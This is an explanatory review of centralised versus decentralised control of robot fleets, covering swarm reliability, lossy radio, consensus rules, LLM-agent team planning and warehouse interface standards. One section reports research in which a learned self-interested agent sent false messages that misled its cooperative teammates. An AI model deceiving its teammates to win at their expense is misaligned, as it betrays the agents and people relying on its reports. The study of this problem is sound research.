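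Before the robots move, a safety program checks the coordinator's plan against every cell that another group's robots could reach in the next step. If the plan is unsafe, the program tests up to 500 alternatives, each changing one or two robots' moves. If none is safe, the whole group waits for a step. When 20% of messages were lost, the program changed fewer than 8% of moves, and no robots collided in the test runs.

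Sun and colleagues also trained a fully decentralised team, in which every robot chose its own moves and sent messages to all the others. The team improved during training with 20 and 40 robots, but with 60 its reward stayed far below that of the grouped fleet. They report no test of a single controller for the whole fleet, so the result suggests that some centralisation helps but doesn't show how much is best.

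The experiment also does not test the failure that critics of central control worry about. Only messages between groups could get lost, and each coordinator always had perfect contact with its own robots. If a coordinator failed, a quarter of the fleet would lose its commands. The proof that the safety program prevents collisions between groups holds only if the program has the correct positions of the other groups' robots, and after a lost message it has only an estimate.

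### When one robot holds back the rest

Decentralised control doesn't remove the separate danger of losing a robot. Winfield and Nembrini (2006) complained in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers asserted the robustness of swarms more often than they analysed it, a complaint Milner and colleagues later repeated. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) disabled robots in a physical swarm and used the measurements in a model, which predicts that larger swarms of this kind are less reliable.

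Their swarm of ten e-pucks had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. Each robot also flashed an infrared signal, and robots that drifted outwards turned back towards the flashes. The method needed at least five robots.

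The researchers disabled robots in two ways and measured how long the others took to get clear. A robot that fails completely is only an obstacle, but one whose motors fail while its lights still flash continues to attract its neighbours and holds them back.

| Failure in a swarm of ten | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no slowdown from the failed robot | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
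| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds, and only 6 runs in 10 reached the beacon |

In the six successful runs with two anchored robots, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

To predict what happens in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a k-out-of-n model, a standard tool in reliability engineering. A system of n parts works as long as at least k of them work. If each robot has probability p of still working after time t, the swarm's reliability is

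R = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n, with p = e^(−t/M).

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of n, and M is a robot's average time before failure. M is set at eight hours, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots made by other manufacturers.

If a swarm needs at least five working robots (k = 5), the model supports the usual belief that larger swarms are more reliable. After 300 minutes, a swarm of ten has a reliability of 0.71 and a swarm of twenty 0.998. But this fixed minimum doesn't account for failed robots that anchor the swarm. A swarm of ten could tolerate one such robot but often not two, so Bjerknes and Winfield raised k to 90% of the swarm size, n.

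They also worked out that the time a swarm needs to leave a failed robot behind is proportional to the number of robots, n, because a larger swarm is both wider, with a diameter proportional to √n, and slower, with a speed proportional to 1/√n. From the 879 seconds for ten robots, they calculated 87.9 seconds per robot.

In a swarm of ten robots, each robot has a 97.0% chance of lasting 879 seconds. The chance that all ten last that long is 0.970^10, or about 0.737. The chance that exactly one fails is 10 × 0.970^9 × 0.030, or about 0.228. The swarm survives in both cases, so its reliability is the sum of these, about 0.97. The same formula gives these results for larger swarms.

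| Robots | Minutes to get clear | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Expected failures in that time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 117 | 8 | 17.3 | less than 0.01 |

Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate, but the expected number of failures nearly quadruples because twice as many robots have twice as long to fail.

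These figures are pessimistic because the model treats every breakdown as the anchoring kind. If the model uses the 387 seconds measured for a dead robot instead of 879, a swarm of 40 has a reliability of 0.94. The 90% rule is also extrapolated from a single swarm size. Bjerknes and Winfield found that raising the robots' average time before failure from 8 to 24 hours increased the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from about 20 robots to 70.

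Reliability falls because repair time grows with the fleet. If a technician removed any stopped robot within ten minutes, regardless of fleet size, the same formula would give 0.983 for ten robots and 0.999 for forty. The larger fleet would then be more reliable, as the traditional argument predicts. A designer therefore needs to know how long a broken robot stays in the way and whether that time increases with fleet size.

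The result applies most directly to what Bjerknes and Winfield call team work, in which robots achieve nothing unless several of them interact. It applies less directly to parallel work, such as separate deliveries, because each robot can finish a job alone. A stalled robot in a narrow aisle can still hold up the robots behind it, but other aisles remain open.

### Unreliable radio

Simulations of decentralised teams often assume that every robot within a certain distance receives every message. In *BotNet*, Selden, Zhou and colleagues (2021) replaced this assumption by combining a simulator of moving robots with a detailed simulator of a radio network. They compared perfect communication with three other cases: a fixed range, a range within which messages arrive only with some probability, and signal strengths based on measurements of real radios.

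In the first task, flocking, ten robots had to match their neighbours' velocities and stay close without colliding. The flock regularly failed to form unless every robot could communicate directly with all the others. The researchers had to make the task easier by giving one robot a fixed velocity and programming the rest to stay with it. Even then, the radio network never formed in some trials, so the robots couldn't begin.

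In the second task, robots had to arrange themselves in a straight line. At each step, every robot fitted a line to its own position and those of the neighbours whose messages it received, then moved towards that line. When messages went missing, robots fitted different lines, and the team sometimes split into several lines. Each robot could then stop as if the task were complete. A short fixed communication range made the final line less accurate, and probabilistic message delivery made the task take longer.

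However, line formation worked almost as well as with perfect communication when signal strengths were based on real measurements. Real links depend less on distance than the simple models assume, so some distant robots can still receive each other's messages. Unreliable delivery can break simple group behaviours, but how badly depends on the task and the pattern of losses.

Taking turns on a shared radio channel is another limit. In BotNet's simplest schedule, one robot transmits in each time slot while the others listen, so in a team of 50 a robot's last reported position can be 49 slots old. The simulated robots could travel at 30 metres per second. If a slot lasts 10 milliseconds, a robot at that speed would move 15 metres between its turns, while a warehouse robot driving at 1 metre per second would move half a metre. Setting up the network took about 140 steps for 5 robots and 2,500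 for 50, and networks of more than 100 robots never formed.

Selden and colleagues didn't test a central controller, which lost messages might disrupt more. Suppose each radio link delivers 90% of messages and nobody resends the lost ones. A message sent directly from a neighbour then arrives 90% of the time. A report that has to pass through five links to reach the controller arrives 59% of the time, and the report and the returning command both get through only 35% of the time. This disadvantage disappears in a building where every robot has a direct link to a server.

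Policies that choose a new move at every step can tolerate many lost messages, because a single loss affects a robot only briefly. Koirala and Campbell tested their collision-avoiding robots with 50%, 75% and 95% of messages missing, although the robots had trained without losses. Success fell gradually at first, but in an example with 95% missing, only one of the four robots reached its goal. If losses are independent, a robot misses three messages in a row from the same teammate 12.5% of the time at a 50% loss rate and 86% of the time at 95%.

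Corrupted messages may do more damage than missing ones, because the receiving robot treats them as information. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) describes a test in which random numbers replaced 20% or 50% of the messages between simulated robots. Teams of up to 32 could still solve the simpler problems with 50% of messages replaced, but the noise clearly reduced success in teams of 48 or more. Larger teams in the same space have more conflicts to settle, so they depend more on the content of their messages.

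Designers can prepare policies for lost messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) lists several methods, including randomly deleting messages during training, storing old messages to use when new ones don't arrive, and learning how long to wait for a late one.

Lost messages can also give one robot too much influence. *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots* (2024) tested groups of five to ten physical robots that shared observations and had to agree on a decision. Larger groups probably lost more messages, which left the robots with different beliefs. When one robot reached a decision, positive feedback in the messages could then push the others to agree with it.

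### When hearing fewer robots helps

A longer communication range can do harm even when every message arrives. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) had a swarm of 50 Kilobots try to agree on the best of several changing sites. Each robot roughly estimated the quality of a site it visited, then broadcast the site's location but not the estimate. It broadcast more often if the site seemed better.

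The swarm began in agreement on a site of quality 0.6, and then a site of quality 0.8 appeared. In 100 simulations with short-range communication, the swarm switched to the better site every time. When every robot could hear every other, the swarm didn't switch reliably. Six runs with physical robots under each condition showed the same pattern. In a simpler simulation, no fully connected swarm of more than ten robots switched.

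This happens because, at each update, a robot picks one of the messages it has received at random and ignores the rest. A robot with m neighbours therefore reads any particular neighbour's message with a probability of about 1/m. If the chosen message names a different site, the robot drops its own opinion and listens again before adopting a new one.

Suppose one robot has found the better site and the other 49 still favour the old one. If every robot can hear all the others, a robot in the majority reads the lone robot's vote only about 2.7% of the time, even though the lone robot broadcasts more often. A majority robot usually has to read such a vote twice to change sides, and that happens less than once in a thousand tries. The lone robot hears almost only votes for the old site, so it soon abandons the better one.

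If a robot has only two neighbours, the newcomer and one supporter of the old site, it reads the newcomer's vote about 56% of the time, and twice in a row about 31% of the time. A small group can then form around the better site and get its neighbours to switch to it.

Very short ranges also caused problems, because robots seldom met and the swarm took a long time to switch. The swarm switched fastest at an intermediate range. Talamali and colleagues also found that news requiring no vote spreads fastest when every robot can hear every other, and that robots with perfect sensors can do well without communicating.

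The harm comes from the voting rule, which discards most of the information a robot receives. A central controller that received the quality estimates could average them. The error in one estimate was about 0.1, so the average of ten would have an error of about 0.03, small enough to tell 0.8 from 0.6. Talamali and colleagues designed their rule for very simple robots, for which a shorter range is an easy improvement. But the experiment doesn't show that a team with less information generally decides better.

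### Robots that send false messages

A robot that relies on its neighbours' messages can be misled by them. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) showed that a robot can learn to send false messages without being programmed to. They trained a cooperative team that exchanged learned messages, then replaced one robot with a self-interested one, which learned to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. They then let the rest of the team resume training.

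In two of the tasks, six robots had to visit every free cell of an area, and a robot earned a reward for each cell it was the first to visit. In the third, 16 robots had to reach separate goals without occupying the same cell. The table gives the average return of each cooperative robot.

| Task | All robots cooperative | One self-interested robot, unable to send | One self-interested robot, able to send | After the team retrained |
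|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting a whole area | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Visiting one side of a divided area | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching separate goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Most of the damage came from the messages, since a self-interested robot that couldn't send any did much less harm. Being able to send messages raised its return by 112% to 229%. To find out what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to turn messages back into maps. The cooperative robots' messages matched the cells they had visited, but the self-interested robot's didn't. False messages had no effect when the robots weren't competing for the same cells.

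The self-interested robot had an unusual advantage because its training used the exact way each teammate's choices responded to its messages, which required access to their networks. An outsider would probably need much more trial and error. The team also had an advantage, because it retrained against a robot whose tricks no longer changed. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case in which both sides keep learning to later work.

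Robots that ignore messages can also disrupt a group. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022) reports experiments in which 100 robots had to agree on one of two options. Some were stubborn and only broadcast a fixed opinion, with half of them supporting each option. When the other robots copied a random neighbour, four stubborn robots were enough to prevent a stable agreement. When, as in the Kilobot experiment, robots that heard a conflicting opinion became undecided before adopting a new one, the group agreed quickly despite 20 stubborn robots. With 30, it often reached a large majority, but the majority switched sides more than once in an hour.

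A central controller can also receive false reports, and one false position could change the commands of many robots. But it can compare all the reports, so if two robots report being in the same cell, it can detect that at least one report is wrong.

### Finding abnormal robots without a central computer

Raveendra, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *SyncSBC*, gave a decentralised swarm a way to make such comparisons. Each of their eight small robots had one forward-facing distance sensor. A network trained centrally on pooled simulation data used a robot's recent readings to recognise whether the whole group was gathering, circling or spreading out. Each robot ran its own copy of the network.

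The robots then exchange their conclusions. In one version, a robot accepts that the group has settled into a behaviour only when its own reading and its neighbours' messages all agree. If a robot repeatedly rejects a behaviour that the others have recognised, the estimated probability that it is abnormal rises.

In one test, the researchers halted robot 7 while the rest spread out, and its estimate rose over time. In another, they gave robots 7 and 8 different movement rules, and both robots' estimates stayed high. The method also helped the swarm change behaviour together. In one run of each method, the last robot switched at most about 2 seconds after the first, compared with 18 to 26 seconds when robots only updated their own beliefs.

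The test of abnormal robots is a demonstration with two scenarios, and the number of false alarms over long periods is unknown. Each robot estimates whether it is abnormal itself. That suits a robot with a jammed wheel and a working radio, but not one that has a dead radio or is malicious, because neither would report the problem. Raveendra and colleagues mention isolating faulty robots and self-repair as possible uses, but didn't test either.

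Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, let robots vote each other out of a swarm. The swarm kept its records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that every robot stores and no single robot can secretly alter. In simulation, the robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles, 25% of it white, and estimated the white share. About every eight minutes, each robot with voting rights listed the robots it suspected, and the swarm removed any robot that appeared on at least half the lists.

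An earlier blockchain method accepted any report within 0.10 of the swarm's current average. Zakir and colleagues defeated it with robots that always reported the average minus 0.09. If half the reports are false and the honest robots report 0.25, the average settles at 0.16. The method then rejects honest reports above 0.26, which lowers the average further.

In the new method, robots don't reveal how they choose their suspects, so a dishonest robot can't keep its false reports just inside a known limit. A new robot must also contribute a number of valid estimates before it can vote. When the swarm required ten estimates instead of one, it removed fewer honest robots and its own estimate had smaller errors. But subtle false reports remained hard to detect. When the swarm started with robots that made such reports, they still made up around a third of its members, and the votes also removed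 honest robots whose patch of floor was unusual.

Zakir and colleagues supported the simulations with demonstrations on physical robots. Their method for choosing which robots to suspect suits this estimate, so another task would need a different method. Even if the swarm votes to ignore a broken robot's reports, the robot can still block an aisle.

### Which failures each arrangement survives

None of these studies tested the same fleet under both kinds of control with the same failures. The table therefore combines their results with inferences from how each kind of control works.

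| What fails | Central controller | Local decisions without messages | Local decisions with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server | The fleet stops, unless a backup takes over or the robots have local rules | The robots carry on, but get no new policies if they learned centrally | Same, provided the messages don't pass through the server |
| A robot | The controller can send others round it, once it knows | Others avoid it if they can sense it, but may queue behind it | Others can also warn each other, but a half-working robot may hold them back |
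| A radio link | The robot must stop or follow local rules | No effect | Often a gradual decline, but some group behaviours break down |
| A robot's honesty | False reports can affect every command, though the controller can cross-check them | Only the robot's movements can mislead others | One robot can do serious harm, which retraining or voting can limit |

Central control also benefits from good local rules. When a robot's reports stop, the controller can't distinguish a broken robot from a broken radio. A robot that is still moving could be in any of 221 cells after ten steps on an open grid, and the controller has to keep other robots out of all of them. If every robot follows a local rule to stop after two steps without contact, the controller has to close only 13 cells.

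## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also plan robots' actions. A program describes the scene, the goal and the possible actions in text, the model writes the next actions, and ordinary control software moves the robots. With several robots, the designer can centralise control by having one model write every robot's plan, or decentralise it by giving each robot its own model and having the models negotiate in text.

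Both arrangements are limited by how much text a model can use well. A central model has to read about every robot at each step. When models converse, each one also reads what the others have written, so the prompts grow with the number of robots and rounds of conversation. Longer prompts take more computation and make a model more likely to overlook a relevant fact.

### An early comparison of four arrangements

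Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, made the comparison that later studies often cite. The work appeared at a robotics conference in 2024 and used the version of GPT-4 from June 2023. It tested four arrangements:

- **Central planner:** one model writes the next action for every robot.
- **Conversation:** the robots' models speak in turn until one of them writes a final plan for the whole team.
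- **Conversation from a draft:** a central model writes a first plan, and the robots' models then discuss it in the same way.
- **Central planner with feedback:** a central model writes the plan, each robot's model checks its own action, and the central model revises the plan until they all agree.

The table gives the share of simulated trials in which the team completed its task, over ten trials at each of four team sizes.

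| Task | Robots | Conversation | Conversation from a draft | Central planner | Central planner with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing boxes between cells | 4 to 32 | 25% | 52.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Passing boxes without collisions | 4 to 32 | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Fetching boxes in a warehouse | 4 to 10 | 0% | 5% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Lifting heavy boxes together | 4 to 10 | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |

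The central planner with feedback did best on every task. Its lead over the plain central planner in the warehouse was far too large to be chance, but in the simplest task it was only three more successes in 40 trials. The plain central planner was competitive in small teams but fell behind as teams grew. Feedback helped because a robot's model could detect a coming collision that the central model had missed.

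This checking took more text. In successful trials, the central planner with feedback used 2 to 22 times as much text as the plain one, depending on the task. Conversation used 12 times as much for passing boxes and 50 times as much for lifting them. The models often repeated each other or kept proposing the same action. A trial failed if they took too many rounds to agree or exceeded the model's limit of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words).

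These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Llama 3.3, which one of the later robot studies uses, can read 128,000 tokens. In some cases, the choice of model also mattered more than how the agents were arranged. With the older GPT-3.5, the central planner's success rate at passing boxes fell from 75% to 12.5%.

The experiment also leaves out the main difficulty of decentralised control, which is that each robot knows only its own surroundings. Every model had full knowledge of the environment, and each conversation ended with one model writing the whole team's actions. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether a model plans better alone, with critics or in a committee.

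*COHERENT* (2024), which describes a central planner for teams of different robots, cites the comparison in favour of central planning. So does *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026), with the condition that the planner gets proper feedback. A survey, *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), concludes that purely central planning gets much worse as robots are added, while purely decentralised planning needs a lot of communication and often performs worse.

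### Separate models with a leader

Separate models did better in a more recent comparison. *DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of two to four different robots, including a fixed arm, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a drone. The robots had to find objects around a home and then pack them, sort them by colour or stack them into a sandwich. Teams of two, three and four succeeded in 65%, 53% and 56% of trials with *COHERENT* as the central planner, and in 80%, 80% and 86% with one GPT-4o model per robot.

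The team with separate models still has a leader. At the start, each robot's model generates a description of the robot's abilities, a proposed division of labour and a short appeal for votes. The winner's proposal becomes the team's plan. Each robot then chooses its own actions from its observations, its memory and the messages it receives. At regular intervals, the leader collects reports from the others and updates the plan. The design is therefore closer to Chen and colleagues' mixed arrangements than to their leaderless conversation.

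The two systems also differ in how they store past events and review mistakes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of separate models alone. It doesn't isolate the effect of team size either, because each additional robot brought new abilities. For example, a drone can search high places that the other robots can't reach, which may make the task easier for a larger team.

Yu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on 30,390 recorded decisions from successful runs. With this model planning for each robot, the teams succeeded in 81%, 78% and 96% of trials. As with CHORUS, central training produced good local decisions.

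### Settling conflicts without conversation

An ordinary program can also manage conflicts between separate models. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simulated vehicles, which each had to visit two, five or nine places and return while staying at least 7 metres apart. Each vehicle's model wrote its own route. A program predicted where both vehicles would be at each moment and, if they would come too close, gave one model the time and place of the conflict. That model wrote a new route, and the other vehicle kept its original one.

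A single model planning for both vehicles was faster when there were few places to visit, but the gap narrowed as the number rose. The reported time for separate planning is the average of the two models' times, so the total computation was about twice that. The study varied the length of the task but not the size of the team. The checking program is a small central component, because it needs both routes.

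*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) used an auction to divide tasks among four simulated defenders, which had to keep two or four intruders out of an area for 40 seconds. In one version, a commander's model assigned every defender's task. In the auction version, each defender used a fixed formula to calculate a bid for every task, and its own model could adjust the bids only by choosing among preset options. The defenders then exchanged bids until they agreed who would do what. A third version used the same bids without the auction, so each defender took the task it rated highest.

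Intruders got in during 32% of trials with a commander, 29% of trials without an auction and 15% of trials with an auction. The auction prevented duplicated effort. With a perfect network, at least two defenders had the same task in 68% of checks without the auction and in none with it.

The commander also avoided duplication, but it made poor use of its defenders. Only 16 of its 39,077 task assignments sent a defender to scout, so intruders went unseen for 59% of the time, compared with 41% for the auction team. The auction team's bidding formula gave scouting a value, and its defenders spent about half their time scouting before they found an intruder.

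Much of the auction team's success may therefore come from the formula. When Ullah and colleagues let the same low-cost model set the formula's weights, intruders got past the auction team in 53% of trials, compared with 32% for the commander. A central program could use the original formula to assign all four defenders, but the researchers did not test one.

A better model also helped the commander. On a perfect network, intruders got in during 15 of 60 trials with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a difference that could be chance. When one defender sent false positions, the better model reduced the number from 22 to 4. The median answer took 2 seconds with the cheaper Flash-Lite and 5.7 seconds with Sol. The simulation paused while the models wrote their answers, but real intruders would keep moving.

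### Learning from a shared board

A system from September 2026 lets robots learn from each other's experience through text. Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026), in *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, gave three simulated robots different language models and had each robot drive to the same goal 30 times. After each round, every model read a shared board of all the robots' policies, results and explanations, then wrote its own robot's next policy. Each policy consisted of five numbers, such as step length and maximum turn, and a preferred action for each of four situations.

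A separate rule suggests whether each model should keep its policy, borrow from the best one, change its own slightly, try a very different one, or combine its ideas with others'. In the complete version, a small neural network in each robot chooses every movement, using the written policy as guidance. These robots are peer-communicating learners.

The robots took a median of 69 time steps to reach the goal without the board or the advice rule, and 56 with both. They took 57 when they followed their written policies directly, without a neural network, and 42 in the complete version.

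The board may have helped, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the advice rule. The complete version also changed the neural network's inputs, rewards and learning method. Each robot carried its experience from one round to the next, so the 90 results for each version aren't independent. Dong and colleagues state that the results "do not support significance tests or causal attribution". They make no claim about larger teams, and they didn't test a central model.

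### Training agents to communicate

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of learned communication between language models, though it doesn't involve robots. The study used reinforcement learning to train teams of small language models with no leader, assigned roles or turn-taking. Each agent works on its own copy of a problem and decides when to send messages and when to read them. It sees the others' reasoning and results only if they send them.

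The whole team receives one reward,

R = S × (1 − 0.25u),

where S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of the team's text allowance that it has used. A team that succeeds with 40% of its allowance earns 0.9. During training, eight separate teams of four attempt each problem. The learning algorithm makes everything written by the members of above-average teams more likely, and everything written by the members of below-average teams less likely. An agent can therefore earn credit for a message that helps a teammate find the answer.

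In one task, each agent receives a private number, and at least one agent must submit a sorted list of all the numbers. Trained teams of four succeeded 93% of the time. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own list, success was 13%. Under that reward, sending a number helps only the other agents, so many agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers and never sent their own.

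The task gets harder as the team grows. If each transfer of a number succeeds independently with probability q, one agent has all N numbers with probability

q^(N−1).

At q = 0.95, this is 0.86 for four agents and 0.46 for sixteen. Keeping it at 0.86 with sixteen agents would require q = 0.99. The chance that at least one member of the team completes the list is higher. But the same formula applies to a central controller that needs a report from every robot, so the result is an argument against depending on complete information under either kind of control.

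Jha and colleagues tested the trained agents in teams of up to sixteen without retraining them. Their lead over the main comparison group, agents trained to imitate successful teams, was 80 percentage points with six agents, 53 with eight and 18 with twelve. Every method did poorly with sixteen. According to the paper's summary, teams of eight solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative, a ratio that is so high because the alternative solved only about 2% of them.

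In the other task, the agents search copies of the same maze for an exit, and the team succeeds when any agent finds it. If each agent working alone succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one third, this probability is 80% for four agents and 96% for eight, so communication can add little to a large team's success rate.

| Agents | Gain from communication over the same number working alone, in percentage points |
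|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

The agents working alone had the same amount of training experience and the same text allowance per agent as those that communicated. With four agents, communication raised success from 80% to 90%. This gain isn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the gain with six agents is. Agents used their messages to claim different branches of the maze and report dead ends, so they repeated less of each other's work.

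All the agents run the same network, which learned from the whole team's data. This is centralised training by Amato's definition, so these gains don't show that agents can learn well without a central learner. The study also covers only two tasks and small models, with one training run per condition.

The baselines include no central coordinator either. In the number task, fifteen agents could each send their number to the sixteenth, which would take 15 deliveries instead of the 240 needed when every agent broadcasts to all the others. The team would then depend on that one agent to record every number correctly, whereas broadcasting gives all sixteen a chance to complete the list.

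## What working fleets use and what decides the choice

Amazon uses central software to assign tasks to its hundreds of thousands of mobile robots, which its robotics division describes in *DEEPFLEET* (2025). Some carry shelves of stock to workstations, and others take packages to the chute for each package's destination. The robots work in hundreds of warehouses, so an average warehouse has very roughly a thousand, well below the 10,000 that central planners have directed in simulation.

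### Predicting traffic in Amazon's warehouses

The paper is about predicting traffic, which Amazon hopes will help it forecast jams, adjust routes and reschedule tasks. The researchers trained four neural networks on records of the robots' movements. Each network then predicted the next 60 seconds for every robot, using a week of data from seven floors kept out of the training.

| Model | What it receives | Parameters | Training data in robot-hours | Position error | Congestion error |
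|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | One robot's recent history and the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as a picture | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 187% |
| Graph-floor | The whole floor as a web of connected places | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

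The position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths, after correcting for differences in timing. The congestion error is the relative error in the predicted share of travel time that robots lose by getting in each other's way. If the true share is 20%, an error of 3.4% means a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%, and an error of 187% means one of about 57%.

The robot-centric model predicted positions much better than two whole-floor models about nine times its size. *DEEPFLEET* concludes that giving every robot a complete view of the floor is an inefficient use of parameters.

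But the robot-centric model also had about seven times as much training data as the robot-floor model. Even so, the robot-floor model predicted the timing of loading and unloading better, with an error of 6.5 compared with 14.9. The graph-floor model receives information about the whole floor and has by far the smallest network, yet it came second at predicting position. It passes information along the links between neighbouring places, so how a network combines information may matter more than how much it receives.

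The results also provide little evidence about whether the robots or a central coordinator should make decisions. Each robot's input includes its destination, which depends on the task the central coordinator gave it. Given that destination, a model may need mostly nearby traffic to predict the next move. Robots with the same local view might still be bad at dividing tasks among themselves. The networks learned to copy recorded behaviour, and none of them controlled a robot in these tests.

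### Fleet managers and a common interface

VDA 5050 is a voluntary interface for messages between mobile robots and a central fleet controller. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) developed it with VDMA, an association of engineering companies. The current version, 3.0.0, is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026).

The controller assigns orders, calculates routes for robots that follow fixed lines, resolves deadlocks and decides when robots recharge. Each robot works out its own position, drives its route and carries out actions such as lifting a load. It must report its status after every relevant event, and at least every 30 seconds.

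An order lists the points a robot should pass. The controller can release the first part of the route and release more as the robot advances. If the robot loses its connection, it continues to the last released point, so a short radio failure needn't stop it.

Under version 3.0, highly autonomous robots can now plan their own detailed routes between waypoints (VDA, 2026). The controller influences these routes by dividing the floor into zones with different rules, such as closed areas and one-way streets. A robot must request access to a "release" zone and stay out if no answer arrives in time. In a "coordinated replanning" zone, it must also submit its planned path for approval, and may offer several alternatives.

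For example, suppose robots 3 and 7 both need to use a junction inside a release zone. The controller admits robot 3 and queues robot 7. If the controller then withdraws robot 3's permission, it has to treat that permission as valid until robot 3 confirms the change, because the message may have been lost and robot 3 could still be driving into the junction.

The interface lets a robot choose its own path across open floor, while the controller decides which robots may use contested space. As a published standard, it is good evidence of what manufacturers and their customers have prepared for, but it doesn't show how many fleets work this way.

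Companies also describe their own products as using central control. In *Warum die Integration mobiler Roboter zur Herausforderung wird*, Christa (2026) interviewed a manager at the warehouse robot maker Geek+ about running thousands of robots under one control system. According to MHW Magazine's *BlueBotics brings forklifts and warehouse robots under one control system*, the Swiss company BlueBotics extended its central dispatcher in November 2026 to forklifts with human drivers.

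The Chinese manufacturer Youibot divides control into three layers, according to 中华网's *推动机器人调度接口国标落地！优艾智合以标准定义协同范式* (2026). A central layer receives orders from the factory's software, a middle layer coordinates the robots and breaks long jobs into steps, and a model on each robot controls its movements. The company also reports a fleet of 80 robots of three types in one chip factory. The article is about a new Chinese standard for the data interfaces of robot dispatch systems, which takes effect in February 2027.

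None of these accounts compares central control with an alternative, but some researchers want to move warehouses away from it. *Включить логистику* (Коршунов, 2026) reports on Decentralized Master-Mind, a method its developers presented in Moscow as a way to reduce the load on the central computer and make the fleet more resistant to failures.

### Drones and robots outdoors

Drone light shows typically rely on a central plan too. Software works out a collision-free path for every drone before take-off. Each drone then steers itself along its path using satellite positioning and makes almost no decisions during the show.

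Researchers have developed partly central, partly decentralised methods for navigating drones through unfamiliar surroundings. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* that the drones' roles in these methods stay fixed after take-off. They also write that swarms without any ranking among their members have rarely reached real-world use, because designers can't easily work out which rules for individual robots will produce the group behaviour they want and often need lengthy trial and error.

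Some outdoor robots work under central control despite a very poor connection. FloatCast is a planner for ocean floats, which drift with the currents but can control their depth. In *Adaptive sampling in the Philippine Sea using autonomous profiling floats and FloatCast*, it controlled four floats that could receive commands only when they surfaced. It calculated new commands once a day because new sea-level data arrived daily. The floats didn't reach the region of interest, so the trial shows that such control is feasible but not that it works well.

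### Radio, delay and terrain

As with the floats, how much a delay matters depends on how quickly the situation changes. A warehouse robot driving at 2 metres per second covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 20 metres in ten seconds. It has to react on its own to avoid a person who steps into the aisle, but it can wait a few seconds for its next task.

A controller can also bridge gaps in radio contact by releasing a longer stretch of route. To keep moving at speed v through a gap of t seconds, a robot with braking distance b needs

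L = vt + b

of released route. At 2 metres per second, with a braking distance of 1 metre, that is 2 metres for a gap of half a second and 21 metres for a gap of ten seconds. To rule out conflicts, the controller must keep other robots off that stretch. Bad radio therefore reduces throughput even if no robot ever stops.

Bandwidth is rarely a problem for position reports. A fleet of 1,000 robots each sending 2 kilobytes a second produces 16 megabits a second, which a well-equipped building can handle. Video needs far more bandwidth. The 96 robots that learned to pack phones through a data centre produced about 5 gigabits a second. A site may therefore have enough bandwidth to control its robots centrally but too little to send all their recordings to a central learner.

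How much of this infrastructure a team can count on depends on where it operates. In a building, the owner can add radio access points until every aisle has coverage. Open water has no walls to block signals, but it has no access points either. The ten boats in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* formed a Wi-Fi network with no central point and found their positions by satellite. Each boat broadcast its position once a second. At its top speed of 1.7 metres per second, it could travel almost three times its own length between broadcasts. Underground, robots get no satellite signal, and rock blocks most radio after a short distance.

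### Mixed manufacturers

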